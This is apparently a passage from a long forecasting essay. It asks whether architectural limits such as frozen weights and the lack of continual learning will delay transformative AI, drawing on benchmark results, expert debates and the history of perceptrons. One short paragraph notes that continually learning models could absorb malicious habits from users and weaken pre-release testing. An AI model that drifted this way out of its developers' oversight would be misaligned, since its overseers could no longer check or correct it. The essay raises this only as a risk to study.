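More data only brings the transformer closer to the best candidate in its own, much narrower range. Byrnes says his argument is the same if the transformer gets 10,000 passes of written reasoning instead of one. He thinks the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will know after millions of steps is to run them, and a developer who does that is no longer training by imitation.

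He applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks an LLM can imitate a man called Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory. He doesn't think it can imitate the learning that changes Joe during that month, at least not well enough to imitate someone spending years building a new field.

A forecaster could easily infer too much from this. Byrnes explicitly says it does not follow that LLMs are dumb or that they can't scale to superintelligence. He also does not address how much of a current model's ability comes from imitation, or whether a system built around an LLM could really keep learning. He expects someone to invent real continual learning, as code that updates weights, "sooner or later", which is too vague to narrow a timeline forecast much.

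#### Learning within the context

Some critics reply that a model can learn without changing its weights. It can write down what it has worked out and build on those notes in later passes. The activations stored from earlier text would then take the place of updated weights. The swap example gives this reply some support, since writing out steps removes the limit on how many the model can do in sequence.

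Byrnes concedes that an LLM could in principle carry out any computation this way, but says it could do so without understanding what it was computing. He imagines developers removing linear algebra from a model's training data and then putting linear algebra textbooks into its context. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrix multiplication, and before that, matrices. The model would have to work through this chain again on every new pass, with the same weights and the same few layers, and its own notes would be no easier to follow than the textbooks. One critic answered that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it would understand them quickly on later passes.

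Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. As in the work of Kraus and colleagues, the dispute is mostly about what models will learn in training, so a proof that a transformer could represent the right procedure doesn't settle it.

Researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning, hoping the transformers will learn how to learn. Byrnes thinks this research confuses that ability with copying what the teacher program found out. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss can then win in five minutes by using the friend's solution. He suggests ending the record while the teacher is still improving and checking whether the transformer goes on to surpass it. A transformer that did so by finding strategies it had never seen would be strong evidence against his view.

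One of Byrnes's critics has a toy result of roughly this kind. The critic trained a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, to imitate a simple algorithm for choosing between gambling machines. After training on runs of 50 steps, the network kept learning successfully until step 100. So imitation can teach a network to learn to some extent. But the algorithm was simple, 100 steps is far fewer than the millions Byrnes has in mind, and the network was not a transformer.

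#### Reinforcement learning and outer loops

Another reply is that current models do much more than imitate. In reinforcement learning, a model that can pick up new information during a long task earns more reward, so training on longer tasks should favour that ability. Byrnes applies his claim to these models too, because their weights are still frozen after training. He also doubts that completing an eight-hour programming task shows learning. He says someone who had spent a hundred years reading code day and night could do it without learning anything new. This is a reasonable warning about benchmarks, but it makes his position harder to test, because he can attribute almost any success to what the model already knew.

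Byrnes's imitation argument does not rule out an outer loop, in which ordinary code collects a model's experience and uses it to update the weights. Developers could retrain a model every night, or add its successful work to the data for its next training run. This would be continual learning by his own definition. He doubts that LLMs in such a loop could develop useful new concepts without human help, but his argument doesn't establish that separate claim. Developers would have to avoid damaging older skills and decide which experiences are worth training on.

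One critic had long agreed that in-context learning is not enough, but said that reasoning from this view had made their predictions worse overall. They now lean towards thinking small changes, such as occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning, will be enough. This is only one person's record, but it shows how someone can be right about a limitation and still forecast poorly by assuming developers won't work around it.

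Byrnes gives forecasters a plausible reason to think that a network with frozen weights can't learn in an open-ended way. To apply this conclusion to the whole system, they also have to believe that outer loops will fail. To put it in b, they have to believe that making those loops work will take more than ordinary improvement.

### A measured shortfall

Data efficiency is easier to measure than real continual learning. Researchers can train a model on as many words as a child hears or reads, then test what it has learned. The BabyLM Challenge, a research competition, does roughly this.

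Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, used BabyLM's results to argue against Tsvi Benson-Tilsen in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate from about 2025. Demski agreed that LLMs need much more data than people to learn the same thing, and that timelines should be longer if this remained true. But reading about BabyLM had made him less worried about this gap. He reported that researchers had brought transformers to about the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with a human-scale amount of data, by adjusting the architecture and training repeatedly on the same text. He compared GPT-2's writing to that of a middle-school pupil. He also noted that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing, so some of the gap could be due to size. He compared current models to a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples but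 struggle to generalise because its brain is small.

Benson-Tilsen replied that if a model given human-scale data only reaches the level of GPT-2, it does much worse than a human.

The BabyLM results are strong evidence against the claim that transformers can't learn fluent language from a human-scale amount of text, but they are consistent with the claim that transformers learn much less from that text than a person would. They also provide little evidence about how quickly a model could learn a job, which may depend more on trial and error than on reading.

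A forecaster should distinguish between a system that lacks an ability and one that has it to a lesser degree. Extra data won't help the first until someone supplies what is missing. But if a system just learns slowly, developers can buy more data, and ordinary improvement may narrow the gap each year. Suppose, to use an invented number, that a model needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person to learn a job. If ordinary improvement halves that requirement every year, models will catch up with people in about ten years. If it cuts the requirement to a quarter every year, they will catch up in about five. And if transformative AI only needs models to learn with ten times a person's experience, because many copies can share what they learn, halving the requirement every year would reach that level in under seven years.

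A shortfall that shrinks like this belongs in F_trend, the trend-case forecast. It may justify moving that forecast's predicted dates later, but it doesn't justify raising b. The forecaster should raise b if the gap stops shrinking while models, data and training methods continue to improve, or if it shrinks too slowly for ordinary improvement to close it in any relevant period.

A shortfall can also be a symptom of a deeper problem. Benson-Tilsen, for example, takes poor data efficiency as one sign that researchers lack key ideas. But the same symptom can have several causes. Demski found that LLMs explained category theory well but made basic mistakes when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way. He could explain this by training that rewards giving an answer over admitting uncertainty, by models answering too quickly, or by a basic weakness in generalising. Only the last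 would suggest a barrier, and even that weakness might disappear in larger models. He had not yet tried the same questions on models that reason at length before answering.

People who agree that current systems fall short can still make very different forecasts. Demski and Benson-Tilsen both thought LLMs needed a lot of data and were weak on novel tasks. Yet in their debate, Benson-Tilsen said Demski gave a 60% probability to AGI by 2030, and put his own probability that AI companies' existing work would produce it by then at less than 4%.

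### What to ask before changing b

When a critic says that current systems lack a needed property, a forecaster should ask which part of the system is limited, under what assumptions, and how small a change would avoid the limit. A critic who answers only the first two questions has shown that a problem exists, but not that it is hard to solve.

Replacing the transformer with a new architecture could leave the limit in place, even when a minor adjustment would remove it. State-space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer, carry information forward from each position to the next. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that common versions, including Mamba, also fall within TC⁰, although this design looks well suited to tracking swaps. The paper describes a minimal change that lets them express and learn this kind of tracking. Another option, covered in *A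 Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), is to run the same layers repeatedly, so that the network takes extra steps internally without writing them out as words.

An architectural change that looks small on paper may still be expensive. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any architecture as easy to run in parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. Parallel processing makes training on enormous amounts of text affordable, so a design that does more work in sequence might be more capable in theory but harder to train at scale. A forecaster should therefore ask whether anyone has made the change work in a large model, and what it cost.

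In the worked example, the forecaster doubled b to 0.6 after reading an essay on why language models can't learn on the job. Suppose they got that figure from an 80% chance that transformative AI needs this ability, complete certainty that current systems lack it, and a 75% chance that ordinary improvement won't supply it:

0.80 × 1.00 × 0.75 = 0.60

On a second reading, they notice that the essay is about a network with frozen weights. They are less sure about a whole system that keeps notes, reasons at length and gets regular retraining, which might already learn as much as transformative AI requires. They lower the certainty to 70% and leave the other two figures alone:

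0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.42

(0.58 × 0.80) + (0.42 × 0.40) = 0.632

The ten-year forecast rises from 56% to about 63%. To bring it back down, a critic would need evidence about the whole system, such as a finding that agents that keep good notes and are regularly retrained still stop improving at a job long before a person would.

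## Testing whether the property is needed: the case of continual learning

The 80% in that calculation is the forecaster's probability that transformative AI must learn on the job. This premise is easy to take for granted because people learn on the job, and an AI that replaced them would seem to have to do the same. Dwarkesh Patel defended it at length in June 2025, and the replies he received show that whether the premise holds depends heavily on what "needed" means.

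### Why Patel thinks workers have to learn

Patel was responding to the claim that AI would transform the economy even if progress stopped. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that companies would still automate white-collar jobs within about five years, because the work is valuable and data on it is easy to collect. In his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel estimated that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

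He based this on more than a hundred hours spent building LLM tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. These are short tasks with text as both input and output, so they should suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. He was more bothered that the score never rose. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and make small improvements with practice, and raw intelligence matters less. The best model he had could rewrite a transcript, but he still hired a person, because the person would learn what he liked.

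He then considered ways a user might teach a model, starting with better instructions. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and gives written notes to the next, who has never played. No student would play well just from reading the notes, however good they became.

Models learn something within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions were better, but the improvement disappeared when the session ended. Summaries preserve only part of what a model learns. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, condenses long sessions into summaries, and Patel found that it would later undo an optimisation that had taken a lot of work because the summary had left out the reason for it.

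The remaining option is further training. Patel's video editors became very good without anyone building a practice environment for each part of their job. A smarter model might design its own exercises from a user's feedback, but Patel thought this would be hard and was unsure how widely it would work.

He made two forecasts at even odds. By 2028, AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. By 2032, it would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to current models, but he briefly defended the second date by noting that seven years is a long time and that the first GPT model had only just come out seven years earlier.

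The argument that something is missing is therefore much more detailed than the argument for when it will arrive. The argument that something is missing also comes from one person's experience in a job where taste matters a lot. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who like Patel expected dramatic change around 2032, replied that something other than learning was holding AI back on most useful tasks. He said the models of mid-2025 couldn't match a person given three hours in programming, usually because they got confused or managed the task badly.

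### How his position has changed

By December 2025, Patel expected continual learning to arrive gradually. He predicted that AI companies would release something under that name in 2026, and that reaching human level might take another five to ten years. That would put human-level continual learning in the early to middle 2030s, if anything later than his previous forecast of 2032.

Patel also had a better argument, about whether training a model for each task is worth the effort. At a dinner, a biologist said part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel agreed that it could, but thought it would not be worth building one training pipeline for the way her lab prepares its slides and another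 for its next small task. Most jobs contain many such tasks, and they change from day to day.

A natural reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately. Patel accepted this for common tools such as web browsers, but not for knowledge specific to one company, which he thought most jobs require.

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel still held that AI could not do whole jobs as competently as people if it could only write notes from one session to the next. He gave no new date. His claim is narrower than the forecaster's premise, because AI might have an enormous effect without doing whole jobs as well as people do. His 2030 date for superintelligence does not depend on AI overcoming this limitation.

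### Three meanings of "needed"

Someone who says that transformative AI needs continual learning could mean any of these:

- **It is logically required.** Nothing without the property could have the effect in question.
- **It is required at a tolerable cost.** AI could manage without the property, but only by using a substitute that costs more than people will pay.
- **It is how humans do it.** People rely on the property, but another method might work as well.

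One coherent counterexample is enough to refute a claim that a property is logically necessary. The machines of the Industrial Revolution did not learn, so people adapted to them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected something similar with language models. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* (2025), he argued that even the models of that time, with no further progress on learning, would transform the economy as people rebuilt their work around what the models could do. He offered little evidence that the change would be large enough, but his scenario is coherent, so it still counts as a counterexample.

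The logical claim is stronger for a more demanding target, such as AI that replaces every office worker, with nobody left to adapt around it. That AI would have to take in facts that no training set contains, such as why last year's plan failed or how a particular client likes to be treated. It would need a lasting record of them, but this could be a file or a database. Whether the network's weights have to change is a separate question.

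Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks Patel has confused what AI needs with how humans work. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025), he wrote that the industry had given up trying to build a bird and was now trying to turn the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. He expects language models to learn continually, though not the way people do, and thinks larger models with better context and memory will do so without a separate breakthrough. The comparison is a fair warning against assuming that AI must copy people, but it can't show that a substitute will work. Engineers knew that flapping wings were unnecessary because they had aircraft that flew without them.

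Most of Patel's examples concern the cost of replacing continual learning. The biologist's laboratory could get its classifier, and a company could build exercises for each of a video editor's tasks, but a person picks up these skills in passing, at almost no extra cost. To decide whether continual learning is needed in this sense, a forecaster has to look at what each substitute can do and what it costs.

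### Longer contexts and memory files

The simplest substitute is to keep all of the model's past input in its context. A large context can hold about two million tokens, or roughly 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, a Transformer article from about January 2026. Beyond that, a system has to rely on saved notes and files.

Mowshowitz thought Patel had underestimated how well this could work. A developer can reset a model to its state before a lesson and try again as often as he likes, which a saxophone teacher can't do with a student. The developer can also give the model tools and millions of words of notes. Mowshowitz was confident that with enough work he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. This doesn't quite answer Patel, because the model would still not have learned to play, though that may not matter to an employer who only wants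 the music.

He had simpler remedies for Patel's other complaints. If the model forgets a user's style, the user can start each session with edited examples. A programmer can record the reason for an optimisation in a comment beside the code, where the model will see it before making changes. Both remedies depend on someone noticing what is worth saving, much of which a good employee does unprompted. They also work best when someone can put the lesson into words, which is why Patel expected summaries to do worse outside programming.

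### Frequent retraining

A developer can also put experience into the weights by training the model again. The old objection is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task makes a network abruptly worse at earlier ones.

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* (Lampinen, 2026) argues that researchers spent too long on the problem of networks losing earlier learning when trained on new material, partly because they studied small networks. Developers now train a language model in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage wiped out the one before. New learning interferes less with earlier learning in larger networks, and pretraining reduces the interference further. Even when performance on an old task drops, the knowledge often survives in the network, and developers can recover it by retraining only the output layers.

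*Teaching AI to learn* is more pessimistic and mentions some evidence that larger language models may forget more. The two accounts may partly concern different situations. Lampinen's best evidence comes from training runs in which developers choose the data and can mix old material with new. A model that trained on whatever its users gave it would lack this protection against forgetting.

Companies have begun to retrain their models frequently. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has used users' sessions to update its Composer model as often as every five hours. Daniel Kokotajlo's group assumed a similar path in *AI 2027*, with weekly and then daily training on experience from real work. Replying to Patel, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI would learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, largely because he expected AI to be speeding up research by then.

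The harder part is deciding what to train on. Greenblatt thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, often after a single case. Reinforcement learning could do the same, but models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example. He thinks both are differences of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, ordinary improvement will eventually close the gap. Patel questions whether models are learning much more from each example. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), he said it was unclear whether training had become much more data-efficient in recent years, since developers had mostly added more and better data.

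Greenblatt thought simple retraining with a little reinforcement learning would already be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that companies didn't offer it as an easy feature. An AI could probably run the retraining itself. That would weaken the argument from the biologist's slides, because a custom training pipeline is expensive mainly when skilled people have to build it.

### Pooling what many copies learn

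A company that runs a million copies of a model can collect what all of them encounter, whereas a person's experience stays with that person. In June 2025, Patel thought this pooling could turn a model that learns on the job into something like a superintelligence, because it would in effect be learning every job in the economy.

By December he expected diminishing returns. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth would rarely see anything important that the others had missed. In August 2026 he emphasized the benefits more, arguing that the company with the most widely used model would pull further ahead as its model learned from the work it did.

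Pooling works best for knowledge that many workplaces share. A million consultants can teach a model what usually goes wrong in a merger, but not why one firm's finance director distrusts a certain forecast. Only copies working at that firm can learn this, and the firm may refuse to let an AI company train on its records. Patel expects AI companies to respond by offering discounts to customers who agree or withholding their best models from those who don't.

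### Updating weights during use

The closest substitute for human learning is a network whose weights change during use. Google's Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger frozen network, and the module adjusts its weights when the input is surprising. A later Google design, Nested Learning, updates different layers at different speeds, so that some change immediately while others retain older knowledge. Google's researchers used it to build HOPE, a model that did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks.

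The evidence for these designs is still limited. Transformer reports that HOPE has at most 1.3 billion parameters, while outside estimates put Google's Gemini 3 Pro at about a trillion. Google showed that HOPE forgets less, but did not test whether it could pick up new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said the design was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, HOPE's lead author, also doubted it would be enough.

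Even a method that worked perfectly could be expensive to run. A chip that has loaded a model's weights can use them to serve thousands of users at once. Patel cites a rough calculation that a model such as DeepSeek V3 runs efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 pieces of text at the same time. If every user had a separate set of weights, the chip would have to load each set separately, and he estimates that a person using a private model alone might need 100 times as much computing power for the same work. A large company with thousands of employees and agents would avoid most of this increase.

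A cheaper method leaves the main weights alone and trains a small set of extra weights, called a low-rank adapter, for each customer. Companies already sell this. It works better for modest changes, such as matching a preferred style, than for adding large new skills.

Continual learning would also make models harder to control. A model that learned from every conversation could pick up false beliefs or malicious habits from its users. Companies now test a fixed model before they release it, and those tests would be less informative if the model kept changing after release. These problems may delay the use of continual learning even after it works.

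### What none of the substitutes does well

Lampinen thinks the main remaining weakness is cumulative learning, in which each new skill makes the next one easier. A mathematician who has learned hundreds of concepts will learn another quickly, and may understand the old ones better as a result. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks, but they learn unfamiliar fields less efficiently than that experience would suggest. They can often learn a new task within their context, but researchers have no general method for carrying what they learn into later work.

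Lampinen sees two possible ways forward. A combination of notes, retrieval and periodic retraining may be enough. The main obstacle would then be the expense and difficulty of updating models often or separately for each user. Or developers may have to remove the division between what a model holds in its context and what it stores in its weights, since the brain has no sharp boundary between the two. He does not say which is more likely. The difference is large for a forecaster, because the first would be part of the trend case and the second could be a barrier.

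He also says that continual learning is "not obviously a necessary feature" for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new area faster than a language model does, but models still appear to have reached new mathematical insights.

### Measuring improvement with experience

The problems in most AI benchmarks are unrelated, so a model gains nothing from having done the earlier ones. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of problems in which earlier ones should help with later ones. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The model may run up to 15 exploratory searches per question and scores higher for using fewer. A model that learns the layout early can answer later questions with fewer searches.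 Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

The other five tasks involve working in a codebase, monitoring radio signals, analysing disease studies, predicting sales and playing poker against opponents with exploitable habits. Two or three specialists checked that each task was realistic and that experience ought to help.

To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped before each problem. Their measure, called normalised gain, is the improvement from memory as a share of the most that was possible:

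gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, on a task with a maximum of 1, has a gain of 0.15/0.60, or 25%. This is about what the best system achieved. The table gives the average gain over all six tasks and the cost of a run for seven of the twelve systems:

| How the system remembers | Model | Gain | Cost |
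|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the full history in its context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises as the history grows | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which saves memories and retrieves the ten most relevant | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Keeps the full history in its context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Writes its own notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
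| ACE, which updates a playbook after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Writes its own notes | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. With GPT-5.4, it clearly beat notes and playbooks, but Mem0 matched it on gain, and the margins of error are wide enough that the top four systems may not differ. The result is evidence against memory files as a substitute for continual learning. The most expensive system was also among the worst at learning.

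Gains varied widely between tasks. Claude Code gained 65% on sales prediction and 44% on the database. The system with the highest average gained almost nothing on the codebase, poker or disease studies. A substitute for continual learning may therefore be good enough for some jobs long before it is good enough for others.

*Beyond Static Intelligence* (Asawa, 2026), a talk about the benchmark, describes how the systems went wrong. One predicted sales that were too high, then too low, then returned to its first prediction instead of trying something in between. Another had notes that applied to the disease study in front of it but decided they belonged to a different study. Both systems had the information available but used it badly, so better models might fix this without any new way of storing memories.

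These results give a critic some of the evidence needed about whole systems, because agents with notes and long histories missed most of the available improvement. But Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that updates weights, and their sequences contain only tens of problems, far fewer than an employee meets in a year. They also measured the available improvement against the best possible score, which a person might not reach. The models date from early 2026, before GPT-6 Astra.

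Performance on unfamiliar games has risen much faster. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and goals by acting. People can solve all of them. The best model scored about 0.5% when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that uses OpenAI's tools for managing context.

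The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much a frozen network can gain from the system around it. It is strong evidence that current systems can learn new rules as they go. It is weaker evidence that they can learn a job, because Asawa and colleagues classify ARC-AGI-3 as a test of skill within a single environment. A job also requires remembering details for months, such as what a client said, and someone who learns new games quickly may still fail to do that.

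### A rule for the forecast

When a critic says that AI needs a property, a forecaster should ask what the best substitute would cost. If it costs ten times what users will pay, wide use has to wait until the price falls. If the cost halved every year, to use an invented rate, a tenfold gap would close in about 3.3 years and a hundredfold gap in about 6.6. Customers with the most valuable work would start sooner. Like a shrinking shortfall, this delay belongs in F_trend. If no substitute works at any price, cheaper computing doesn't help and someone has to find the missing idea, so that possibility belongs in b.

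In the worked example, the forecaster had reached a b of 0.42 by multiplying 80% (the property is needed), 70% (current systems lack it) and 75% (ordinary improvement won't supply it). They had already lowered the second figure because notes and retraining might provide enough learning, so they shouldn't lower the first for the same reason. What remains is whether AI could transform the world while learning less on the job than a person does. Suppose Mowshowitz's point about rebuilding work around the models persuades them to reduce the 80% to 60%:

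0.60 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.315

(0.685 × 0.80) + (0.315 × 0.40) = 0.674

The ten-year forecast rises from about 63% to 67%.

Now suppose the forecaster makes the same reduction for a different reason, which is that a substitute exists but costs ten times too much. The value of b is again 0.315, but the 10.5 percentage points that have left the barrier case now come with a delay of 3.3 years. If F_trend rises in a straight line between the second and tenth years, the chance of arrival by year ten in these cases is about 0.51 instead of 0.80:

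(0.58 × 0.80) + (0.105 × 0.51) + (0.315 × 0.40) = 0.644

Most of the increase has gone. Over ten years, an expensive substitute is only slightly better than a barrier, which has a 0.40 chance of being overcome by then. The difference is larger by year 25, when the chance of arrival is about 0.92 with the expensive substitute and 0.75 with the barrier.

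## How earlier claims of architectural limits turned out

The forecaster's estimate of b still includes a 75% chance that ordinary improvement won't supply the missing ability. Critics have made similar claims about neural networks since the 1960s, and many are old enough to check. The table sorts ten of them by what overcame the limit: larger scale, a new training method, added tools or steps, a new architecture, or nothing so far. The last column gives the number of years from the claim to the first clear answer.

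| Who and when | Said to be missing | What happened | Remedy | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, 1969 | A good way to train networks with several layers | Backpropagation caught on in 1986 | New training method | 17 |
| Minsky and Papert, 1988 | Backpropagation that copes with large, hard problems | OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, by 2020 | Scale | At most 32 |
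| Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, 1988 | Recombining known parts: anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" | Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had measured the failure in 2018, trained a transformer to match people on such tests in 2023 | New training method | 35, or 5 from the 2018 tests |
| Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 1994 | Learning links between distant parts of a sequence | The LSTM, a recurrent network with a protected memory, appeared in 1997 | New architecture | 3 |
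| François Chollet, 2019 (ARC-AGI-1) | Working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples | A preview of OpenAI's o3 passed 75% in December 2024 | New training method | 5 |
| Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues, 2022 | Planning a series of moves | OpenAI's o1 solved nearly all the standard block-stacking problems in 2024 | New training method | 2 |
| Yann LeCun, 2022 | Knowing that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023 | Scale | 1 |
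| Gary Marcus, 2022 | What general intelligence needs beyond larger models | Marcus and his opponents still disagree | None so far | 4 and counting |
| Lukas Berglund and colleagues, 2023 | Inferring "B is A" after training on "A is B" (the reversal curse) | Researchers at Meta largely fixed it in 2024 by adding reversed text to the training data | New training method | 1 |
| ARC Prize Foundation, 2026 (ARC-AGI-3) | Learning an unfamiliar game by playing it | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it | Better model, added tools | 0.5 |

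Only one of the ten limits needed a new architecture, but ordinary improvement did not overcome all the others. Larger models and better software, which count as ordinary improvement, overcame three. Backpropagation and the LSTM overcame two more, but they were new ideas, so someone forecasting in 1969 or 1994 should have put those limits in the barrier case. Marcus's claim is still open. The other four depend on what a forecaster calls a new idea. For example, both o1 and o3 came from training models to reason at length, which some people call a breakthrough and others a refinement. Ordinary improvement therefore overcame between three and seven of the ten.

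Larger scale has sometimes produced abilities that researchers expected to need a special design. GPT-3, released in 2020, could pick up a new task from a few examples in its context, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Gwern pointed out in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that it used an architecture from 2018, while many researchers were designing complicated systems to get the same ability. Gwern also thought that recurrent networks would probably have worked with enough compute, and that transformers mattered mostly for efficiency. If so, even the 1994 limit was partly a matter of scale.

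Other cases are hard to classify. Standard attention compares every position in a text with every other, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the computation. Gwern surveyed the many proposed replacements in mid-2023 and found that none had displaced the standard transformer outside a few niches. By October 2026, most of the leading models in ITHome's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) had contexts of about a million tokens. Outsiders don't know what each company changed, so they can't tell whether hardware, engineering or a new form of attention made the longer contexts possible.

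### Perceptrons

The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt developed at Cornell in the late 1950s, had one layer of adjustable weights. It multiplied each input by a weight, added the results and switched on if the total exceeded a threshold. Rosenblatt showed that if suitable weights existed for a task, his training procedure would find them after a finite number of corrections.

For some very simple tasks, no such weights exist. One is "exclusive or", in which the output should be on when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires:

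- t ≥ 0, so that the output stays off when both inputs are off
- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone switches it on
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that it stays off when both inputs are on

The second condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least as large as t, so w₁ + w₂ is also greater than t, which contradicts the third condition.

Adding one hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. The unit switches on only when both inputs are on, and then strongly suppresses the output. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows, from publications of the time and interviews with many of those involved, that researchers knew this by 1961. But they lacked a general way to train such units, because a trainer knows what the network's final output should have been but not what each hidden unit should have done.

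Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on this for years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and around 1965 he moved on to adaptive antennas. A group at the Stanford Research Institute also gave up, hired a former student of Minsky's, and began building a robot based on symbolic reasoning.

Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* came out in 1969, after much of the field had already turned away from perceptrons. It proved that a perceptron can tell whether an image has an odd number of black squares only if at least one of its units takes input from the whole image. To tell whether a shape is all in one piece, a perceptron needs units that take input from more and more points as the image grows. An ordinary computer program can do both easily. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper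 photograph has an odd number of dots either. He also said that Minsky and Papert had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure.

Minsky and Papert's proofs are still correct, as is the later proof about transformers that answer in one pass. They were mistaken about networks with more layers, for which they had no proof, only an "intuitive judgement" that the extension was "sterile". They called it an important research problem to confirm or reject that judgement. Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks were a dead end, but Papert (1988) wrote that it had demonstrated "something much less than this".

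A solution existed within a couple of years. Paul Werbos, then a doctoral student at Harvard, said he took one to Minsky in 1970 or 1971 and found him uninterested. Minsky remembered the idea when Olazaran interviewed him, and said it typically needed 100,000 repetitions, couldn't learn anything difficult, and had perhaps required too much computation for the computers of 1970. Werbos's thesis committee didn't think the method was enough for a doctorate by itself, so he applied it to a problem in political science.

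David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method popular in 1986 under the name backpropagation. Earlier units had switched abruptly from off to on, so a small change to a weight usually had no effect and gave no clue about which way to adjust it. Rumelhart and his colleagues used units whose output rises along a smooth curve. Training can then work backwards from the errors at the output:

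error of a hidden unit = slope of its curve × sum of (error of each output unit × weight of the connection to it)

A hidden unit gets a large correction if it has a strong connection to an output that was badly wrong. Others had reached similar methods independently, including Yann LeCun in 1985, long before he became a critic of language models.

Werbos proposed the remedy, a new training method, about ten years after the 1961 review, and the method took another fifteen years to spread. Part of those fifteen years was spent waiting for cheaper, better hardware to make it practical. Minsky told Olazaran that learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, whereas a million was "not so bad" by the late 1980s.

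In 1988, Minsky and Papert were still unconvinced by backpropagation. They warned that such methods perform worse on larger problems, and they were right that nobody had proved otherwise. Researchers later used backpropagation to train GPT-3.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 so that memorised knowledge would help very little. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The second version came out in March 2025, when the best reasoning models scored below 10%. By December, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached about 54%.

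In 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the first version of ARC-AGI but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, which came out that March. According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third tests whether an agent can adapt to a new interactive environment as it goes. The gap between the scores is strong evidence that passing the first test did not show a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules.

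GPT-6 Astra did much better on the third version in September, but its score depended heavily on the test software:

| Model | Software | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Standard | 62.7% | About $26,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning switched off | OpenAI adapter | 96.7% | |
| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | OpenAI adapter | 99.9% | About $19,000 |

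With the standard software, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. Neither feature is specific to games. On games that Astra solved with both the standard software and the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

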